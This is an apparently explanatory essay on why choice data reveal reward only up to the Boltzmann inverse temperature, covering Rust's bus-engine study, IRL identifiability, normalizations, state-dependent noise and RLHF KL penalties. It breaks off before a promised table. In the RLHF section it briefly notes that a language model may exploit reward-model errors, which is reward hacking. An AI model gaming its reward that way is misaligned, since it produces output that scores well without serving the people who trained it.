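# Confounding of reward scale with Boltzmann temperature and state-dependent noise

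## Softmax choice and inferred rewards

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often try to infer what people value from what they choose. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, while economists, who have worked on it for longer, treat it as estimating discrete choice models. People are inconsistent, and the same person may choose differently on different days from what look like the same options. Most work in both fields handles this with the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule, under which a person chooses better options more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. The rule combines a reward, which represents what the person values, with a number that represents how reliably the person acts on it, and an analyst who sees only the choices can have trouble telling the two apart.

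Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. In a well-known study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 to try to infer the costs as Zurcher saw them. Some of these costs, such as the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down unexpectedly, don't appear in the company's accounts. If Zurcher had considered only mileage and always minimized long-run cost, he would have replaced every engine when it passed some fixed mileage. But he replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and let another run to 387,300. No single cutoff can explain both decisions, so a model of Zurcher's choices needs some randomness.

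### States, rewards and values

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields and sets out their shared vocabulary. A state, s, is the situation in which a person makes a choice. For Zurcher, it is the mileage on an engine at the start of the month. An action, a, is one of the options available in that state, here keeping or replacing the engine. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff, which is always negative for Zurcher because it is a cost. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

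Immediate reward alone does not explain a sensible choice. A new engine costs thousands of dollars today and saves on maintenance for years. The quantity that drives the choice is therefore the value of an action, Q, which adds the future to the present:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′. p(s′ | s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, V(s′) is the value of being in s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a one-off choice, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers, there are no later rewards, so Q is just the reward.

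### The softmax rule

The rule turns values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The denominator sums over all the actions a′ available in the state, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β ≥ 0 is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

With two options, a and b, the formula becomes much simpler. Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b cancels the denominator and leaves exp(β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]). Taking the logarithm gives

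log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β × [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. The bracket on the right is the reward gap, the difference in value between two options in the same state. Solving for the probability gives P(a | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), which produces these numbers:

| Reward gap | Chance of taking the better option, β = 1 | Chance of taking the better option, β = 2 |
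|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% |

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the gap, so choices alone determine only the product of the two. The table also shows that large gaps are hard to measure. Near zero, a small change in the gap changes the probability a lot, but at β = 1, distinguishing a gap of 4 from a gap of 8 requires many choices because the probabilities are 98% and 99.97%.

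The formula can also be used to infer differences in value from choice probabilities. In one of Rust's fitted models, the chance of replacing an engine with 450,000 miles on it is about 7% a month. The log-odds of replacing it are then log(0.07/0.93), or about −2.6, so with β set to 1, the value of keeping the engine for another month is about 2.6 units higher in the model than the value of replacing it.

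The softmax rule depends only on the gaps between option values, so adding the same constant to every option in a state doesn't change the choice probabilities. In tasks with many steps, "potential shaping" also leaves the policy unchanged. It adds γ times the expected value of h(s′), minus h(s), to the reward, for any function h of the state. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that for a known environment, discount factor and β, these shifts are the only changes to the reward that preserve the policy. This additive ambiguity differs from the multiplicative one between reward and β, because the shifts preserve the gaps in Q, while rescaling the reward multiplies them. In *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, Xu and Ji (2026) use softmax models to score how well people play puzzles and educational games. They remove the additive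 ambiguity by subtracting the average value of the actions in each state, but they still need a separate step to fix the scale.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) traces the softmax formula to a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options depend only on the gap between them, regardless of what other options are available. With three or more options, this condition and the requirement that better options get higher probability force the exponential form. The condition fails when options are near-duplicates. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability in total, although there are only two different things to say. With only two options, as in much preference data, the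 condition hardly restricts the formula, because any increasing function of the gap satisfies it. The exact percentages in the table then depend on an assumed curve shape.

### Mistakes or hidden reasons

One of two common explanations for why a person takes the lower-valued option is that people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann choice as an inability to optimize the true reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a similar view of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of AI outputs. In the standard approach, β is a fixed measure of how noisy those judgments are overall.

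Economists usually interpret the error term differently. Rust objected to simply adding one to a model of optimal choice, because this assumes both that Zurcher optimizes and that he randomly departs from the optimum. Rust instead treated the error as factors that Zurcher observed but the analyst did not. These might include a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, or a lack of free service bays that month.

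In the random utility model, the person always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a separate hidden influence on each action. The analyst assumes these influences are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, which is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail.

The softmax rule can then be derived by measuring everything in units of 1/β and writing v(i) = βQ(s,i). The probability that option i's total falls below x is exp(−e^(v(i)−x)). Option k is chosen if its total equals some x and all the other totals fall below x. Multiplying the density of k's total at x by the probabilities that the other totals fall below x gives e^(v(k)) e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(v(i)) over all options. Integrating over x, using the substitution u = e^(−x), gives e^(v(k))/S, the softmax probability of option k.

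Choice data cannot show why a person's choices follow the softmax formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the data are identical whether the person has hidden influences that follow a Gumbel distribution or randomizes on purpose because the model gives a bonus for spreading choices out. This holds even in tasks with many steps. An explanation based on mistakes must also predict the same choice frequencies if it leads to the softmax formula.

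The difference matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a person chooses option b 27% of the time and option a otherwise. If b is a slip, software that always picked a would help the person. If the person had a good reason for b each time, the same software would be wrong 27% of the time.

### A warning about the word "temperature"

By analogy with physics, temperature should mean 1/β, so that a higher temperature makes choices more random. Some papers use the opposite convention, in which a higher temperature makes choices less random. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) multiplies values by β and calls β a temperature parameter. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, a study of how people pick which tasks to practice, does the same with a parameter τ. Rawat and Rust divide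 by a scale σ, equal to 1/β in the notation used here, and use the letter β for the discount factor.

Other names for the parameter are less likely to mislead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "rationality coefficient", *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one branch of economics uses "precision", and Xu and Ji interpret β as a person's ability. Readers of any paper need to check whether the parameter multiplies or divides value. If it multiplies value, a larger parameter means steadier choices.

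### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood. The analyst writes down a reward with unknown parameters, computes the probability that the softmax rule gives to each observed choice, and looks for the parameters that maximize the product of these probabilities. In practice it is easier to add up their logarithms. This sum, the log-likelihood, is zero if the model predicted every choice with certainty and negative otherwise.

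Suppose someone faces the same two options 100 times and chooses a 73 times. The best-fitting probability of choosing a is 0.73, which corresponds to β times the reward gap being about 1 and gives a log-likelihood of −58.3. A model that treats each choice as a coin flip scores −69.3. A model that gives a a probability of 95% scores −84.6, worse than the coin flip, even though it correctly favors a. The log-likelihood therefore depends on both which option a model favors and how confident its predictions are. Most models use one β for all states, but some let the noise vary by state so that their confidence can vary too.

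Fitting is slower in tasks with many steps because each candidate set of reward parameters implies new Q values. Rust's method solves for Q within each iteration of the search, and evaluating the likelihood once took about four minutes on a 1980s IBM PC.

A higher log-likelihood on the data used for fitting does not show that a model is better, because adding parameters never lowers it. In Rust's results for 8,156 monthly observations, a model in which operating costs rise linearly with mileage had a log-likelihood of −300.3. A model with a separate cost for each of 90 mileage bands reached −261.6, but a statistical test did not reject the linear model in its favor. There were so few buses at high mileages that the flexible model's estimated chance of replacement there was 0 or 1, depending on what had happened to a single bus.

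Held-out scoring guards against this. The analyst fits the model on some of the choices and computes the log-likelihood of the rest. If the model assigns zero probability to any held-out choice, its score is minus infinity.

### Prediction, ordering and magnitude

Held-out log-likelihood directly measures how well an inferred reward predicts more choices of the same kind, but it is a much less reliable guide to choices in new conditions. Two of Rust's cost curves fitted almost equally well (log-likelihoods of −296.5 and −297.9), yet one implied that the chance of replacement climbs steeply beyond 300,000 miles and the other that it falls after 350,000. Rust eventually asked Zurcher, who picked curves in which the chance levels off at 7 or 8%.

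A reward can fit behavior perfectly and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always reproduce observed behavior exactly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. For a manager who replaces 90% of worn-out engines, this reward makes buying an engine more attractive than not buying one, regardless of any later savings. If the company announced that it would scrap the buses next month, the fitted reward would still predict replacement 90% of the time, but a real manager would stop buying engines.

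Analysts often want to know the order in which a person ranks options or policies. Someone building a route planner, for example, needs to know which route drivers would rank first. Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A wrong ordering is a serious fault here because the planner searches for the route with the highest reward.

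Magnitude, meaning how much better one option is than another, requires more information than ordering. Suppose two people rank three options the same way, but the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the first person and 10, 1 and 0 to the second. If each can have either the middle option for certain or a 20% chance of the best one and otherwise the worst, the first person should take the sure thing (1 against an expected 0.4) and the second should gamble (an expected 2 against 1). Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten would not change either answer. That common factor matters when someone weighs those rewards against a sum of money or another person's loss, and choice frequencies alone do not determine it.

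## Why choices reveal only reward divided by temperature

Choices determine only the reward gap divided by the temperature, or equivalently the gap multiplied by β. An analyst who doubles every reward and halves β therefore describes the person differently but makes exactly the same predictions.

### The scaling proof

For a single choice, if we multiply every reward r(a) by any positive number c and divide β by c, the exponent for each option changes from β × r(a) to (β/c) × c × r(a). These are equal, so every choice probability stays the same.

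With two options, a gap of 4 and β = 0.5 give a log-odds of 2, and so do a gap of 1 and β = 2. In both cases the person takes the better option 88% of the time. Adding a third option doesn't help:

| | Rewards | β | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences, erratic choices | 8, 4, 0 | 0.5 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Weak preferences, steady choices | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |

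In tasks with many steps, the exponent contains Q rather than the immediate reward, so the proof must also show that Q scales with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define two softmax models for such tasks. A "Boltzmann-rational" person knows the value of each action if all later choices are optimal, and applies the softmax rule to those values. The optimal values are the only solution of

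Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Multiply both sides by c. Because c is positive, the largest of the numbers c × Q(s′,a′) is c times the largest Q(s′,a′), so c × Q solves the equation for the reward c × r. All optimal values are therefore c times as large, and dividing β by c cancels the change.

In the "maximum causal entropy" model, the person gets a bonus for spreading choices out. The bonus is a weight, α, times the entropy of the choice probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Rawat and Rust explain that engineers use such a bonus because it keeps a learning program trying every action. The weight α equals 1/β, so β now appears in the values as well as in the choice rule:

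Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′,a′))

If we replace r with c × r and β with β/c, then c × Q solves the new equation. The exponent, (β/c) × c × Q, is still βQ, and the factor in front of the logarithm changes from 1/β to c/β. The whole right-hand side is therefore c times what it was, which matches the left. Since this equation also has only one solution, the new values are c × Q, and the choice probabilities are unchanged.

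The entropy weight has gone from 1/β to c/β, so it must grow by the same factor as the reward. The person maximizes reward plus α times entropy, and multiplying that whole sum by c does not change which policy is best, but multiplying only the reward can. Suppose one path leads to two options worth 1 each and another leads to a single option worth 1.2, with β = 2 and no discounting. The first path is then worth 1 + ½ log 2, or about 1.35, and the person takes it 57% of the time. Multiplying both the rewards and the entropy weight by 4 gives values of 5.39 and 4.8, and at β = 0.5 the person still takes the first path 57% of the time. If the analyst multiplies the rewards by 4 but leaves the entropy weight at 0.5, the first path is worth only 4.35 and the prediction drops to 44%.

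### A ridge in the likelihood

For the person who chose a 73 times out of 100, the fit is best when β times the reward gap is about 1. A gap of 1 with β = 1, a gap of 10 with β = 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 with β = 10 all fit equally well. If the log-likelihood is plotted against the gap and β, the best-fitting points form a curved ridge of constant height. Moving off the ridge to a product of 2 lowers the log-likelihood from −58.3 to −66.7.

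More data make the estimate of the product of the reward gap and β more precise, but they don't separate the two. After 100 choices, a 95% confidence interval for the product runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. After 10,000 choices in the same proportions, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04. But a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 still fits exactly as well as a gap of 1 with β = 1.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives this from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends as the parameters move away from their true values. For one comparison with reward gap Δ and probability q of choosing the first option, the information about Δ and β is q(1−q) times the matrix

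| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | β² | βΔ |
| β | βΔ | Δ² |

The determinant is β² × Δ² − (βΔ)², which is zero, so the log-likelihood is flat in one direction, in which Δ grows and β shrinks by the same percentage. Another choice between the same options adds a matrix with the same flat direction. Comparisons between other pairs of options add new gaps, but raising all the rewards and lowering β by the same percentage still leaves every prediction unchanged.

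The amount of data needed to learn even which option is better depends on the product βδ. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to tell a gap of δ from a gap of −δ when β is known. With an error rate of at most 5% and βδ = 0.1, the bound is about 324 comparisons, whether the person has a weak preference and average steadiness (δ = 0.1, β = 1) or an average preference and very erratic choices (δ = 1, β = 0.1).

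Bayesian methods still give a single answer, but the prior determines where it falls along the ridge. Suppose unlimited data have shown that β times the gap is 4, and the analyst started with independent normal priors on the logarithms of β and the gap, with both quantities centered on 1. If the two priors are equally wide, the central estimates are a gap of 2 and β = 2. If the prior variance for β is a tenth of that for the gap, the estimates are a gap of 3.5 and β = 1.1. Swapping the variances swaps the estimates. In the equal case, with a standard deviation of 1 on each logarithm, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 6.4, and more choices will not shrink it.

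Many fitting programs penalize large reward weights to prevent overfitting, which amounts to an easily overlooked prior on reward size. If β is free and unpenalized, the program can always improve its score by shrinking the weights and raising β, so the search never converges.

### What one unknown constant leaves intact

If β is unknown but the same in every state, the fitted reward is the true one multiplied by an unknown positive number. Ratios of reward weights are unaffected. Suppose that in a fitted model of drivers' route choices, each extra minute lowers the log-odds of taking a route by 0.1 and each extra dollar lowers them by 0.4. Both numbers are β times a reward weight, so β cancels when one is divided by the other. A minute is worth 25 cents to these drivers, or $15 an hour, for any β. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behavior, notes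 that such a value of time also requires exogeneity, which means that drivers' unrecorded reasons for choosing a route are unrelated to its time and cost. If faster routes are also prettier, for example, the ratio will be wrong whatever the value of β.

Skalse and colleagues find that, when β is known, the reward is still ambiguous up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its expected reward the same. If β is unknown, the reward can also be multiplied by a positive constant. They prove that such multiplication preserves the ranking of gambles over whole courses of action. A planner that uses the fitted reward will therefore find the same best policy as one that uses the true reward, provided that the environment and the choice model are right.

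The ratios of reward differences can be recovered because the person chooses inconsistently. Someone who always chose the best option would reveal only an ordering, and would behave identically whether three options were worth 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. For a softmax chooser, the log-odds of choosing the best option over the middle one equal those of choosing the middle over the worst in the first case, and are nine times as large in the second. This works only if the noise has the softmax form, because the analyst uses that curve to convert choice frequencies into relative reward differences.

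Choices alone don't reveal how large a reward difference is, or whether it is larger for one person or dataset than for another. How much this matters depends on how much β varies between people, which is hard to measure when their true reward gaps are unknown. Xing analysed an existing dataset in which the experimenter set the gaps. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of the log-odds against the true gap, which is β, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. Under the model, these two participants have a 61% and a 94% chance of being right at a gap of one unit. An analyst who didn't know the gaps and assumed the same β for everyone would conclude that one participant saw a difference six times as large as the other did. People's β may vary more or less than this when they choose what they like,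 because judging angles is not the same as having preferences.

Psychologists face this problem when they relate β to other traits. In a typical experiment, participants learn by trial and error which option pays best. The standard model moves the estimated value of an option toward each new reward by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, and then applies the softmax rule. It usually assumes that 100 points feel like 100 units of reward to everyone. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) drop that assumption and give each person a weight that converts points into felt reward. The model then has no unique solution unless the analyst fixes either the weight or β, so a trait that seems to go with steadier choices may instead go with caring more about points. They describe the recoverable quantity as β divided by the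 weight, but it must be β times the weight, because values grow in proportion to the weight under their learning rule. The learning rate is recoverable either way.

They also simulated a task of detecting faint signals, where only the ratios between signal strength, noise and the person's threshold for reporting a signal affect behavior. They generated 20 participants with 200 trials each and made a background factor shift the threshold. When they fixed the noise at 1, as most researchers do, the analysis correctly tied the factor to the threshold. When they fixed the signal strength instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise. When they fixed the threshold, the factor had only a weak negative correlation with signal strength and an even weaker one with the noise.

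Researchers use both ways of fixing the scale. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits one family of learning models with an inverse temperature and another with a "reinforcement sensitivity" that scales the differences in value. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms*, which compares age groups and people with and without autism, keeps β in the softmax formula but calls it "value sensitivity". A low estimate could mean that a group chooses more erratically or that the rewards matter less to it, whatever the parameter is called.

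### When the scale matters again

An unknown scale is harmless as long as the reward is the only thing that someone maximizes. It matters once another term joins the reward. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained on the score alone may exploit errors in the reward model, so developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, often the same language model before this stage of training. Writing λ for the weight of the penalty (many papers write β, which here means inverse temperature), the goal is to maximize

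expected r(x,y) − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy being trained and π_ref the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

To find the best policy, define π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r and substituting it into the goal gives the average of λ log Z(x) minus λ × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this result as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses and notes that a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero.

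The solution depends on r/λ, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. Suppose the reference policy gives one response 10% of the time and another 90%, the rarer response scores 1 point higher, and λ = 1. Training raises the rarer response's probability to 23%. With every reward doubled, the probability rises to 45%, and with every reward quadrupled, it rises to 86%, even though the reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order.

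Developers usually fit reward models with β set to 1, so the scale of the rewards depends on how steady the annotators were. If two groups of annotators have identical values but one has twice the β of the other, the steadier group's reward model will have gaps twice as large. Using the same λ for both would in effect halve the penalty for the steadier group's model, and the resulting language model would move further from the reference. Retuning λ for each reward model avoids this.

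Experiments confirm that the penalty's relative weight matters. As one baseline, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divided the penalty weight by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. In the formula, this is equivalent to multiplying the reward by the round number. It gave notably better results than a constant weight. The paper also tested "reference resets", in which the current policy becomes the new reference after each round. In theory, both methods have the same best policy in every round if training fully converges, but resets did better in practice, which the formula does not predict. The paper's explanation is that the reset penalty holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

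Restricting the range of the reward also limits how much training can change the odds between responses at a given penalty weight λ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyzes reward models with scores between −1 and 1. The scores of two responses can then differ by at most 2, so training to the optimum can multiply the odds of one response over the other by at most exp(2/λ), or about 55 when λ = 0.5.

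Scale also matters when a learned reward is added to one that already has units. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a handwritten reward and learns a correction to add to it. Its choice model has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 in the units of the handwritten reward. The loss function discourages corrections where the handwritten reward agrees with people's choices. Where they disagree, the loss favors lowering the reward of the overrated option.

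Suppose three courses of action, A, B and C, are truly worth 10, 6 and 8, and the handwritten reward gets A and C right but gives B 12. If people choose between A and B with β = 0.25, the log-odds in favor of A are 1. A model fitted with β = 1 that leaves A at 10 will lower B only to 9, which wrongly puts it above C. Comparing B with C would reveal the conflict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also weaken the pull toward zero correction over successive rounds. The problem doesn't come up in their main experiments because they simulated the choices with the same formula they used for fitting.

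### The usual normalizations

To get a single answer, analysts impose a normalization, an extra condition that picks one point on the ridge. The most common is β = 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax choice between two options, usually uses this normalization, so its fitted rewards are in units of log-odds.

A second approach leaves β free and requires the vector of reward weights to have length 1. A third requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use this third condition to personalize language models. They train a separate version of a model for each of several qualities of a response, infer from a user's choices how much each quality matters, and blend the versions in those proportions. The blend depends only on the proportions, not on the overall size of the weights. Because the condition fixes that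 size, it no longer trades off against the temperature, so they can put a prior on the temperature and learn about it from the data.

Both conditions depend on each feature's units. Switching from minutes to hours multiplies the weight on time by 60, which changes the length and sum of the weights even though the person's behavior is the same. Shen and colleagues therefore divide each quality score by its standard deviation before fitting. Neither condition allows all the weights to be zero, so the analyst has to model a person who cares about none of the features as having preferences but choosing at random.

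### Blind inverse game theory

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows in detail what a normalization can achieve. Its method, Blind-IGT, infers payoffs from the moves of two players in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player follows the softmax rule in response to the other's mix of moves. The payoff of each pair of moves is a weighted sum of known features. The weights θ and the temperature τ = 1/β are unknown.

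Taking the log-odds of each move against a baseline move turns the model into a set of linear equations:

X θ = τ y

The vector y holds the log-odds. Each row of X shows how the features change when a player switches from the baseline move to another, averaged over the opponent's moves. If θ and τ solve the equations, so do kθ and kτ for any positive k. Virk and colleagues therefore assume the length of θ is known and set it to 1.

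They prove that θ and τ are then unique if and only if the columns of X are linearly independent and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The columns are dependent if, for example, two features always change together. Uniformly random choices give y = 0, so there is no preference to measure. The proof also shows how to compute θ and τ. With independent columns, the equations have exactly one solution for the ratio θ/τ, and it is not zero because y is not. Since θ has length 1, the ratio has length 1/τ, which gives τ, and multiplying the ratio by τ gives θ.

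The estimator follows the same steps with real frequencies:

1. Count how often each player makes each move.
2. Use these frequencies to build X and y.
3. Estimate the ratio θ/τ by least squares.
4. Divide the assumed length of θ by the length of this ratio to get τ, and multiply the ratio by τ to get θ.

In simulated games the errors in both θ and τ fell roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halved them. Virk and colleagues then compared Blind-IGT with the standard method, which assumes a temperature. They used random games with ten moves per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations, and averaged over 50 trials:

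| Method | Assumed temperature | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-IGT | none | 0.124 |
| Standard | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.503 |
| Standard | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. When the true length of θ is 1, assuming half the true temperature halves the length of the estimate, which alone produces an error of 0.5. Assuming double the temperature doubles the length, which produces an error of 1. Blind-IGT avoids this without being given the temperature, but only because it is given the true length of θ. Like the standard method, it needs one correct number from outside the data.

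Virk and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed length of θ is wrong. They simulated games with 20 moves per player and eight features, set the true length to 5 and the true temperature to 2, and ran the estimator with assumed lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature was off by the same factor as the assumed length, so it ranged from about 0.2 to about 20. The error in the direction of θ, meaning the relative importance of the features, stayed low throughout. However, the simulated players followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the estimated direction can also be wrong when that model is wrong.

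### A convention, not a measurement

The estimated temperature in that test varied a hundredfold while the predicted moves stayed the same, so no held-out score could have shown which assumed length was correct. Normalization therefore sets the units of an estimate but adds no information about the person beyond what the choices reveal.

Normalized numbers become a problem when someone compares them between people. Suppose one unit of the first feature adds 3 to person A's log-odds of choosing an option, and one unit of the second adds 4. For person B, the first adds 5 and the second adds 0.

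| Normalization | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | weights 3 and 4, β = 1 | weights 5 and 0, β = 1 |
| Length 1 | weights 0.6 and 0.8, β = 5 | weights 1 and 0, β = 5 |
| Sum of 1 | weights 0.43 and 0.57, β = 7 | weights 1 and 0, β = 5 |

A and B appear equally rational when the weights are scaled to length 1, but A appears 40% more rational when they are scaled to add up to 1. For each person, all three rows make the same predictions, so more choices of this kind couldn't show who is more rational. That would require a measurement that fixes the reward scale independently of these choices.

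The same problem can arise within a single study. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small grid world and inferred how much it valued each position, with β = 1. They then measured how much value the model lost by not taking the best action for where it seemed to believe it was. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Other settings of β changed the scale of the values, but the loss was still smaller when the model could reason first. However, the values before and after reasoning come from separate fits, so their units may differ, and changing β in both fits at once can't rule this out.

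Okcu and colleagues also report the total expected loss compared with knowing the true position, which was 0.681 before reasoning and 0.582 after. Poor choice of action accounted for 69% of that loss before reasoning and 46% after. These shares are ratios, so they do not depend on the units.

A normalization becomes a substantive assumption when it fixes more than the ridge leaves free. van Maanen and Miletić repeat a warning from Donkin, Brown and Heathcote about fixing the scale separately in every condition of an experiment. Suppose the same people face the same choices when rested and when tired, and the analyst assumes that their rewards don't change. The analyst can harmlessly set β = 1 for the rested condition, but also setting it to 1 for the tired condition means assuming that tiredness has no effect on noise, which the data may contradict.

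The model of Shen and colleagues would have a similar problem if they fixed its temperature. Their weights add up to one, and they rescale the scores so that no quality differs by more than 1 between two responses. With the temperature set to 1, the log-odds would stay between −1 and 1, so the model could never assign a choice a probability above 73%. It would be wrong about a user who reliably picked the same kind of response.

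## What choices reveal when noise varies by state

If β is the same in every state, an analyst who assumes the wrong value stretches or shrinks the whole fitted reward but leaves its ordering intact. However, people don't take equal care over everything. Someone may compare prices closely at home and hardly at all in a crowded shop, or answer the first questions of a long survey carefully and rush through the rest. To allow for this, an analyst can let the inverse temperature depend on the state:

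P(a | s) = exp(β(s) Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β(s) Q(s,a′))

Economists call this heteroskedastic choice because the spread of the errors differs between situations. The log-odds between two options are now β(s) times the reward gap, so the scaling argument applies to each state separately. If we multiply all the reward gaps in one state by 3 and divide that state's β(s) by 3, every prediction stays the same. An analyst who studies one-off choices in 50 states has 50 unknown multipliers instead of one, unless some constraint links the rewards in different states.

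If every β(s) is positive, the analyst can recover the ranking of options within each state, because the better option gets the higher probability. With three or more options, the analyst can also recover the ratios of the value gaps within a state. For example, if the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 and β(s) = 0.25, the log-odds between neighboring options are both 0.25, so the analyst can tell that the middle option lies halfway between the others. But the analyst can't tell whether a gap in one state is larger than a gap in another.

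### An example with two states

Suppose that in a quiet state the options differ by one unit of a good x, which is worth 1 to the person, and β = 1. In a noisy state they differ by one unit of another good y, which is worth 2, and β = 0.25. The log-odds of taking the better option are 1 × 1 = 1 in the quiet state and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 in the noisy one, so the person takes the option with more x 73% of the time and the option with more y 62%.

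An analyst who assumes that β is 1 everywhere will conclude that x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.5. Any other constant β changes both values by the same factor, so y is still estimated at half the value of x, although it is really worth twice as much. Software that used the fitted reward to choose between x and y for the person would take x, and the person would lose 1 unit of value each time.

More choices from the same two states won't expose the mistake, because the fitted model predicts both shares exactly. So do many others, which disagree widely about the new choice:

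| Value of y | β in the noisy state | Chance of taking y in the noisy state | Chance of taking y over x in a quiet state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 62% | 99.99% |

Because y is worth twice as much as x, the constant-β fit puts them in the wrong order whenever β in the quiet state is more than twice β in the noisy state. In the angle-judging experiment that Xing analyzed, β differed sixfold between two participants, but this doesn't show how much one person's β varies between states.

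### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational, so that Q assumes optimal choices later on. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − max Q(s,a′)

The best action has an advantage of zero. Any other action has a negative advantage, which is what the person loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Under β(s), the log-odds of an action against the best one are β(s) × A(s,a). An analyst who assumes a constant β sets these log-odds equal to β times the recovered advantage, so

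recovered advantage = [β(s)/β] × A(s,a)

A reward with these recovered advantages always exists, because the analyst can set each action's immediate reward equal to its recovered advantage. The best action in each state then has a reward of 0 and the others have lower rewards, so every state has an optimal value of 0 and the advantages match the recovered ones.

Multiplying advantages by the positive factor β(s)/β leaves negative ones negative and zeros at zero. The best action in each state is therefore still the best, and the recovered reward has the same optimal policy as the true one. But the scaling changes how much a suboptimal policy appears to lose. A policy's expected total reward minus the optimal value of the starting state equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages of its actions. Each advantage is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the optimal value of the next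 state, minus the optimal value of the current one, so in the discounted sum the optimal values cancel from one step to the next, except for that of the starting state. The analyst's version of this sum multiplies each advantage by β(s)/β, so it understates the loss from mistakes in noisy states, where β(s) is less than β.

Suppose a task takes the person through the quiet state and then the noisy one, with no discounting, and the choice in the first doesn't affect the second. With an assumed β of 1, the losses are:

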